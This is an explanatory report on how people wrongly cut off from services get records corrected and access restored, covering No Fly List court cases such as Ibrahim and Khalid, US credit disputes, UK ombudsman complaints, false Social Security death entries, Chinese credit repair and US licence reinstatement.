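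In April 2015 the government announced the new procedure for all US citizens and permanent residents. Hina Shamsi, an ACLU lawyer, told The Intercept that one client received a one-sentence explanation, which said that he had travelled to a particular country in a particular year. The remaining plaintiffs asked for a hearing before a neutral decision-maker. Brown refused in 2016, and in 2019 an appeals court upheld the new process, which gave travellers a right to some reasons but no right to question the witnesses those reasons relied on.

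### Removal from the list during a lawsuit

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, said FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List. According to his complaint, they offered to help get him off it if he informed on members of his mosque, and he refused. He later sued from Sweden. In 2016, the government removed him from the list and asked the court to dismiss his claim as moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide.

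After Yonas Fikre sued over his placement on the No Fly List, the government removed him and declared that it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end his lawsuit, because the declaration did not rule out listing him again if he did the same kind of thing in future, such as attending a similar mosque. A defendant that stops what it was doing after someone sues has to show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again.

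The court allowed Fikre's lawsuit to continue. Otherwise, an agency could remove each person who sued from its list, avoid a ruling on its methods and later put them back on the list. The court assumed that Fikre's allegations were true and did not decide whether the government had listed him unlawfully. It left open the possibility that later evidence could change the result.

### Khalid's two cases

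Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, was still on the No Fly List. In 2019 an airline refused to let him board a flight from Pakistan to the United States. He applied for redress and then sued over both his No Fly status and his entry on the broader watchlist.

Two agencies had made these decisions, which the law sends to different courts. Only a federal appeals court can set aside an order by the head of TSA, while a challenge to the Threat Screening Center's watchlist decision has to start in a district court. Khalid's lawsuit therefore split in two, and the appeals court in Washington decided both parts on 14 April 2026.

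In *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that being on the watchlist was harming Khalid. It could lead to searches at land borders and was allegedly delaying his wife's visa. But everyone on the No Fly List must also be on the watchlist, so if a district court removed him from the watchlist, he would come off the No Fly List too. That would undo the TSA order keeping him on it. The majority held that the district court had no power to undo that order, and so could not hear his claim while the order stood.

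The dissenting judge argued that a district court would be overruling only the center. That would in practice end the TSA order's effect, but the district court would not have reviewed the order. The center can already do the same by removing someone from the watchlist on its own. The judge also pointed out that TSA never decides whether a person belongs on the watchlist, but asks the center and relies on its answer.

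The majority said that Khalid first has to get off the No Fly List and can then challenge the watchlist entry in a district court. He can also seek redress again after another travel problem. The center reviews citizens' entries twice a year, and he might be able to challenge a newer decision that the TSA order does not cover. The majority did not decide whether any such decision already gave the district court power to hear his case.

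Getting off the No Fly List is difficult. In *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (Pillard, 2026), the court rejected Khalid's petition. It dismissed his religious freedom claim because he had no definite plans for a pilgrimage that required flying through US airspace, and it rejected his other claims on their merits. Under the court's earlier decisions, Americans have a right to travel but no fundamental right to do so by plane, and the redress process is fair enough to satisfy the Constitution.

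Khalid also argued that there was no good evidence against him. The unclassified summary cited his "association with a known terrorist organization", without naming it, and doubts about his candour in an FBI interview in 2012, when he was 16 or 17. He replied that he had told the truth as he remembered it and had no links to terrorists. The judges read the secret evidence in private and found that it supported the order. They described their review of such facts as highly deferential.

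Pillard mentioned another traveller, Tarhuni, whose notice referred to the nature and purpose of his trip to Libya in 2011 and 2012. Tarhuni responded with a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government took him off the list. Khalid's summary gave him much less to respond to. The secret evidence may have been strong, but his failure to rebut it is little evidence that it was.

Under the two rulings, neither court could directly review the center's decision while the TSA order stood. The appeals court could review only the order, and found it reasonable for TSA to rely on the center's analysis. The district court could have examined the center's decision, but could not hear the case until the order was gone.

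### Credit-file disputes

Correcting a US credit file is cheaper and quicker. A consumer can dispute an error with the credit bureau for free, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. It must notify the company that supplied the information, usually a lender, within five business days. If that company does not confirm the item in time, the bureau must delete or correct it.

The credit bureau generally sends the dispute to the lender through an automated system called e-OSCAR, with a short code such as "not his or hers" and sometimes the consumer's comments and documents. The lender compares the details with its records and tells the bureau to keep, change or delete the item. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2012 that the bureaus resolved about 15 per cent of disputed items themselves and passed on the rest.

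This exchange catches copying errors well. If a lender reported a $400 balance and the bureau recorded $4,000, comparing the two records reveals the mistake. It can miss an error in the original record, because the bureau's copy contains the same error and the two match. In the courier's case, the state might confirm that an Anna Berg owes $400 without checking which Anna Berg. She should send proof of her full date of birth and ask the state to compare it with the court's record.

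US courts have required credit bureaus and lenders to do more than compare databases when a consumer disputes an item. A federal appeals court held in *Cushman v. Trans Union* in 1997 that a bureau may have to look beyond the source of the item, and another held in *Johnson v. MBNA* in 2004 that a lender must make a reasonable investigation. But in January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax, one of the three largest bureaus, to pay $15 million, finding among other things that it had ignored documents consumers sent with their disputes.

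The best evidence on how often disputes change credit files comes from a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, in which researchers helped about 1,000 consumers check their reports from the three large bureaus. About a quarter found and disputed an error that might affect their credit score. Roughly four in five of those people had at least one report changed. Among all participants, 13 per cent had a change in their score, and about 5 per cent had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan.

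These figures are a much better guide to error rates than a bureau's ordinary dispute statistics, because the researchers helped everyone in the sample look for mistakes instead of waiting for complaints. A changed file does not prove that the consumer was right, since a bureau must delete even an accurate item if the lender fails to answer. Some errors may also have gone uncorrected. When the commission later contacted people whose disputes had left some items in place, nearly 70 per cent still believed that at least one of those items was wrong.

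A consumer can dispute a debt directly with the lender, but under federal law she can generally sue the lender over a poor investigation only if the lender received the dispute from a credit bureau. The courier should therefore dispute the debt with the bureau even if she is also writing to the state.

### The UK Financial Ombudsman Service

British bank customers can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to them and independent of the banks. They have to complain to the bank first. The bank usually has up to eight weeks to reply, and the customer then has six months to go to the ombudsman. An investigator suggests an outcome, and either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. That decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

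The ombudsman decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so it can look at the evidence afresh. This matters most for Cifas markers, the shared fraud entries that can lead other banks to refuse someone. A typical complaint involves a student whose account received stolen money. The bank may have good evidence that the money was stolen but little evidence that the student knew. Messages from a supposed employer telling him to pass on his "wages" might support his complaint, especially if the bank never asked for them.

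In published decisions, ombudsmen have told banks to remove markers when the evidence amounted only to suspicion, and have sometimes awarded compensation for distress. Ombudsmen have upheld markers when a customer's story kept changing or the records contradicted it. Removing a marker also helps the customer at other banks that share the database.

Closed accounts are harder to recover. A bank's terms usually let it close an account after giving notice, and the ombudsman generally respects that choice. A customer has a better chance of compensation if the bank closed the account immediately without good grounds, gave too little notice or kept the balance for too long. A customer who wins may receive several hundred pounds without getting the account back.

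The bank can give the ombudsman sensitive evidence in confidence, and the customer may see only a summary. This resembles the use of secret evidence in Khalid's case, but the ombudsman does not have to defer to the bank's view of the evidence. Customers should also get more information before they complain, because UK rules for contracts made from 28 April 2026 generally require 90 days' notice and a sufficiently detailed reason for closing a payment account, with exceptions for suspected crime.

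The ombudsman finds in the customer's favour in roughly a third of all complaints, but that figure covers everything from car loans to investments. Even a separate figure for fraud markers would have the same weakness as the 65 per cent in the earlier example, because it would leave out any student who never learns about the marker or who accepts the bank's first answer.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in how quickly they can restore the service and whose records they can change.

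| Remedy | Cost to the person | Usual time | Can it suspend the cut-off meanwhile? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the organisation | Usually free | Days to weeks | Yes, if the organisation agrees | That organisation |
| US traveller redress | Free | No overall limit | No automatic suspension | Government screening agencies, but not an airline's own ban |
| US credit-file dispute | Free | 30 days, sometimes 45 | No, the item normally stays until the bureau decides | The bureau, and a lender that finds an error must tell the other national bureaus it reported to |
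| UK ombudsman | Free | Often months | Not normally | The bank in the complaint |
| Lawsuit | Court fees and often a lawyer | Months to years | Yes, if a judge grants a temporary order | The parties to the case |

Complaining to the organisation is usually the best first step after an obvious false match, because an employee can fix it in minutes. The person should still keep track of the deadline for a formal appeal, which may keep running while the organisation considers the complaint.

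Lawsuits are slow, but usually only a court can force an unwilling agency to restore a service before the case ends. US judges did this for many of the foreign students whose records the government terminated in 2025. A court can also order corrections to several databases at once if one defendant controls them. The Latif ruling, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, describes an earlier case in which the government had put a student named Ibrahim on the No Fly List by human error in 2004. The judge in that case ordered the government to purge every reference to the mistake from its databases, but refused to overturn a later denial of her visa.

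An agency could also pause each cut-off automatically until it has decided the appeal. In the example of 1,000 cut-offs, this would protect 30 wrongly cut-off people, but 16 others would also keep the service meanwhile. The pause would also attract more appeals. If 20 per cent of the rightly cut-off people appealed to gain time, 160 of them would keep the service during the pause. That may be acceptable when the dispute is about a driver's unpaid fine, since the driver is no more dangerous than before. It is harder to accept for a passenger who has attacked a flight crew. In that case, a decision within two or three days would be safer than a long pause.

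## Restoring services and correcting copied records

When the courier wins her appeal, the licensing agency lifts her suspension that day. But her insurance policy is still cancelled, the credit bureau still shows the $400 debt and she is still a month behind on her loan, because the agency has changed only its own record.

Some of the remaining records, such as the record of the debt, are false. If the insurer updates its data nightly, the bureau monthly and a firm that screens drivers for employers quarterly, the mistake could remain on file for up to three months after the appeal.

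Other records are true but exist only because of the mistake. The courier did miss a loan payment and spend several weeks without insurance. A credit bureau does not have to delete an accurate record, and an insurer may charge more after a gap in cover. US visa forms ask whether an applicant has ever been refused a visa, so a traveller has to keep disclosing even a mistaken refusal. The courier may also owe a reinstatement fee, or have to renew a licence that expired during the suspension.

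### The repair procedure

The order of repair matters, because a copy that someone corrects before the source may revert at the next update. In the courier's case, the agency would take these steps:

1. Correct the source. The agency deletes the suspension and the link to the other Anna Berg, and the state withdraws the debt it reported under the courier's details.
2. Find every recipient. The agency checks its log of outgoing data and asks each recipient whether it passed the entry on.
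3. Push the correction. It writes to all of them at once, without waiting for the next scheduled update, and gives the date from which the entry was wrong.
4. Confirm that each recipient acted. An automatic receipt proves only that a message arrived, so the agency asks for the corrected record or looks it up.
5. Block re-entry. The overnight program will match the same two women again unless it stores a note that they are different people, as TSA does with its Cleared List.
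6. Compensate. The agency refunds any fee, pays for lost shifts and higher premiums, and asks the lender to withdraw the missed payment.

The block should cover only this pair of records. If the agency exempted the courier from all matching, it would also miss a fine she really owed.

### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford University, had to sue to get most of these steps taken after the US government put her on the No Fly List by mistake. *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (Alsup, 2014), the trial judge's ruling, traces the error to a paper form.

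In November 2004 an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, nominated her to several watchlists. The form told agents to tick the lists on which a person should not appear. Kelley instead ticked the four lists he wanted her on and left the No Fly List and a border-inspection list blank, so she was added to those two, and the computers then accurately copied his mistaken answers.

On 2 January 2005 airline staff in San Francisco called the police, who handcuffed Ibrahim and held her for about two hours. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. The screening center that runs the central watchlist decided she did not belong on the No Fly List and removed her, and she flew to Hawaii the next day. But the center kept her in the central database, which supplies the other lists.

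A State Department official had a stack of visas, including Ibrahim's, to revoke because of FBI entries. The official wrote that the cases contained "virtually no derogatory information". Phoning each FBI agent would have taken too long, so the department treated the opening of an investigation as reason enough. It revoked her visa on 31 January, and a colleague later described the idea as "revoke first and resolve the issues later". Ibrahim learned of the revocation in March, when she tried to fly back from Kuala Lumpur on a ticket that had cost about a month's salary.

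The wrongly completed form may not have caused the loss of her visa. Kelley had meant to put her on the visa watchlist anyway, and the officials relied on the existence of an investigation, so a correct form could have had the same result. Alsup found only that she had good reason to suspect a connection.

Her status then changed repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | Removed from the Selectee List, and added around the same time to lists used by Canada and Australia |
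| September 2006 | Removed from the central database |
| March 2007 | Returned to the central database |
| May 2007 | Removed again |
| October 2009 | Returned under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard, with copies to a visa database and a border database |

The trial record did not show whether the other lists were updated after each removal. TSA took almost a year to answer her complaint, then wrote only that it had modified records where a correction was warranted. She sued in January 2006. The government admitted the mistake in May 2013, according to the appeals court's 2019 opinion. Kelley learned of it that September, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

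In January 2014 Alsup ordered the government to search its watchlists and records, ten of which he named, for traces of the 2004 form. Deleting the data from the central database would not have removed copies that other agencies had already received. Alsup compared such data to "a bad credit report that will never go away". The agencies had to delete every reference to the mistaken designations or add a correction in the same paragraph. Officials had until 15 April to describe under oath what they had done with each list.

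Adding a correction to an entry, instead of deleting it, warns anyone who later finds an old copy. But a program that checks only whether an entry exists will ignore the correction and stop the person again. A system that keeps corrected entries therefore needs a separate field that prevents the program from acting on them.

The Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance with the Court's January 14, 2014 Order* (2014) attached sworn certifications from the FBI, the screening center, Homeland Security, the State Department and the National Counterterrorism Center. These are much better evidence than a log of sent messages, because an official who lies under oath commits a crime. But each body certified only its own systems, and the judge could not order Canada or Australia to search theirs.

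The corrections did not get Ibrahim back into the United States. The embassy in Kuala Lumpur refused her another visa on 14 April 2014, the day before the government certified the corrections, according to Papers, Please!'s *FBI tells Dr. Ibrahim she's not on the "no-fly" list* (2014). Government lawyers had conceded that she was not a threat. But Alsup had read the classified information behind the 2009 and 2013 refusals, found that it was separate from Kelley's mistake, and held that the court could not overturn those refusals. One of the grounds for the latest refusal covers the spouses and children of people who are barred. She had still not been allowed to return by January 2019.

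Her daughter, a US citizen, missed her flight to testify at the trial. Screeners had matched her to an entry about admission to the country, although those rules do not apply to citizens. Border officials noticed within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, but still asked the airline to contact them when she checked in. They corrected her record the next day, too late for her original flight.

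Ibrahim received cash settlements from the local authorities and other non-federal defendants, but the judgment against the federal government brought her only corrections and information. Her law firm worked without pay, and the trial court cut the fees it claimed by almost 90 per cent, though the appeals court ordered a recalculation in 2019. Few firms would risk going unpaid to help a courier with a false $400 debt.

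### Proving that a death entry is false

A living person whom the US Social Security Administration has recorded as dead normally has to visit one of its offices to correct the record. According to its *What should I do if I am incorrectly listed as deceased*, the agency asks for one current identity document, such as a passport, driving licence, school record or health insurance card. The document must be an original or a copy certified by the body that issued it.

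Staff instructions from the Social Security Administration (2026) call for a face-to-face interview, with some exceptions. If the report came through the programme that matches state death records, staff must also obtain a copy of the death certificate, which should help establish whose death it was. The agency then removes the death from its records.

Buyers of the death file receive the deletion in their next update. According to NTIS's *LADMF* page, these updates are not cumulative, so a buyer must apply every one in order. If a bank skips the update containing a customer's deletion, it can still list her as dead even after applying all the later ones correctly.

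The Social Security Administration (SSA) also offers a letter to show to banks, doctors and others, with a template in its *Language Exhibits for Erroneous Death Cases* (2023). In the letter, SSA states that its records wrongly showed the person as deceased and adds, "Please change your records to show the correct information." The letter sets no deadline and does not ask for confirmation. SSA will write to an organisation itself only if the person names that organisation and signs a consent form. This protects the person's privacy but leaves them to find out who has a copy of the incorrect record.

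The letter is good evidence, but its wording doesn't compel anyone to act. Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?*, an October 2026 guide, overstates its force by telling readers to use it to "compel" institutions to reopen their accounts. Credit reporting law requires a credit bureau to investigate disputes, so the person should send it the letter as part of a formal dispute. A bank may correct its file and still decline to reopen an account.

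Correcting SSA's own records does not always restore its payments. In a sample of 175 corrected cases, the SSA Office of the Inspector General found two people whose payment records SSA had not updated to reinstate their benefits. The sample came from 24,219 beneficiaries with a false death entry between 2020 and 2024, so the total number of people in this position was probably between about 30 and 1,000. SSA admitted its mistake to Sandra Hazel in 2022, but she was still struggling with the effects two years later, according to CBS News' *A Brooklyn woman was wrongly deemed dead by the government*.

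A false death record can also reappear after it has been corrected. SSA has declared Helen Cvik, a 94-year-old from Dallas, dead four times since 2017, including twice in 2025, according to FOX 4's *Social Security accidentally declares Dallas woman dead four times since 2017*. After the fourth time, her daughter took her to a local office to prove that she was alive. The office referred them to a processing centre in Illinois, where staff asked how long her mother had been dead. The family was left with a $5,000 bill for insurance, prescriptions and assisted living.

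SSA never explained the four errors to the family. The inspector general found poor documentation, which also leaves staff without an explanation when another report arrives. In 61 of the 175 cases, staff had not created the required record. One cause may be that SSA has two sets of instructions for these cases, and the set staff usually follow does not mention the other.

SSA could require a death certificate before accepting a new death report about anyone it has wrongly recorded as dead. It cannot permanently block reports about that person, because it will eventually need to record their actual death.

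The need for such a check may grow. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) announced in October that the agency had added 17 million missing dates of death since the start of the Trump administration, but gave no error rate. If 0.1 per cent of those dates were assigned to living people, 17,000 people would have to prove they were alive. The agency identified 12,504 false entries in 2025.

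### China's credit repair measures

China restores access on a much larger scale, although its "credit repair" mostly concerns accurate entries. When a debtor pays late, the authorities end the consequences of a default that did happen. Someone with a wrong entry needs it corrected, and should not have to pay or wait for that.

Chinese courts recorded 2.821 million restorations in 2024, compared with 2.457 million new defaulter entries. The difference of 364,000 was about 4 per cent of the list. Both totals include companies and individuals. At the 2024 rate of removal, an average entry would last about three years. The figures do not show how soon each person could buy a train ticket or borrow again.

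The central bank's one-time measure applies only to individuals. The bank's credit database normally keeps a late payment for five years after the borrower repays. Under the measure, the database stopped displaying overdue amounts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) that dated from 2020 to 2025, if the borrower had repaid in full by the end of March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. A lender that checks the database now will not see these late payments, but one that saved an earlier report may still have a record of them.

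Hiding true arrears gives lenders less information, which could make them more cautious with everyone. The small limit and the requirement to repay reduce that risk. Studies of bankruptcy flags also suggest that borrowers can get considerably more credit once an old flag is removed.

Separate credit repair rules took effect on 1 April 2026. They cover public records of misconduct, such as penalties from regulators, and mainly affect companies. They class misconduct as minor, ordinary or serious. Records of ordinary misconduct generally stay public for three months to a year, and those of serious misconduct for one to three years. A company that has corrected the problem can apply for repair after the minimum period. These rules do not replace the central bank's rules on personal borrowing, and a listed defaulter must still go to the court that made the entry.

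### Restoring driving licences in the United States

Abolishing a penalty does not restore every driver's licence. When Texas ended its extra fees for drivers in September 2019, estimates at the time suggested that about 630,000 people could get their licences back immediately. About 350,000 more first had to pay a reinstatement fee, and others were still suspended for a different reason. These are estimates of eligibility and don't measure how many people returned to driving legally.

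Programmes that require an application can lose people at every step. Suppose a state offers to waive reinstatement fees, its letters reach 85 per cent of eligible drivers, 60 per cent of those drivers apply, and 70 per cent of applicants complete the paperwork. About 36 per cent of eligible drivers would get a licence back. Roughly 430,000 Texans could have sought a restricted licence but did not have one, which suggests that such losses can be large.

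Take-up can be far lower for other records. J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr reported in 2020 that only 6.5 per cent of eligible people in Michigan had a criminal conviction set aside within five years of qualifying. They had to apply to a court, so the figure does not predict how many drivers would use a simpler fee waiver. Michigan began clearing many convictions automatically in 2023.

A state that already knows who qualifies can lift the suspension, cancel the fee and notify the driver without an application. Apel and Chien found that employment rose more in states with automatic or retroactive restoration, which supports this approach, though their estimates are uncertain. An automatic programme still has to check for other suspensions and include them in the notice. Otherwise, a driver who learns that one suspension has ended may commit an offence by driving while another is in force.

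### Measures an operator should publish

An operator should publish the median number of days from the cut-off to the day the person can use the service again, counting people who are still waiting. Suppose an agency wrongly cuts off 100 people on the same day. It reinstates 40 within 10 days and 20 more between days 11 and 90, and the other 40 are still waiting after that. The median for the 60 reinstated people is at most 10 days, but the median for all 100 is between 11 and 90. Publishing the time by which 90 per cent have been reinstated would also show long waits that the median hides.

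The second measure is the share of recipients that confirm they have corrected the record. If an agency sends a correction to 40 organisations, 36 acknowledge it and 30 confirm that they have changed the record, the share is 75 per cent. The agency should also report how many people have no uncorrected copies left. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten copies of a wrong entry, and recipients correct 95 per cent of the copies. The remaining 500 could affect as few as 50 people, with ten each, or as many as 500, with one each.

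Finally, the operator should publish how many people it cuts off again for the same reason within a year of a correction. The audit of false death entries counted the beneficiaries with at least one false entry, but not how many had two or more. The operator should also count repeat cut-offs by organisations that copied its records, since a bank that reloads an old file can close an account again without the operator knowing. To find them, the operator can contact a random sample of reinstated people after six months and ask whether anyone has refused them since.
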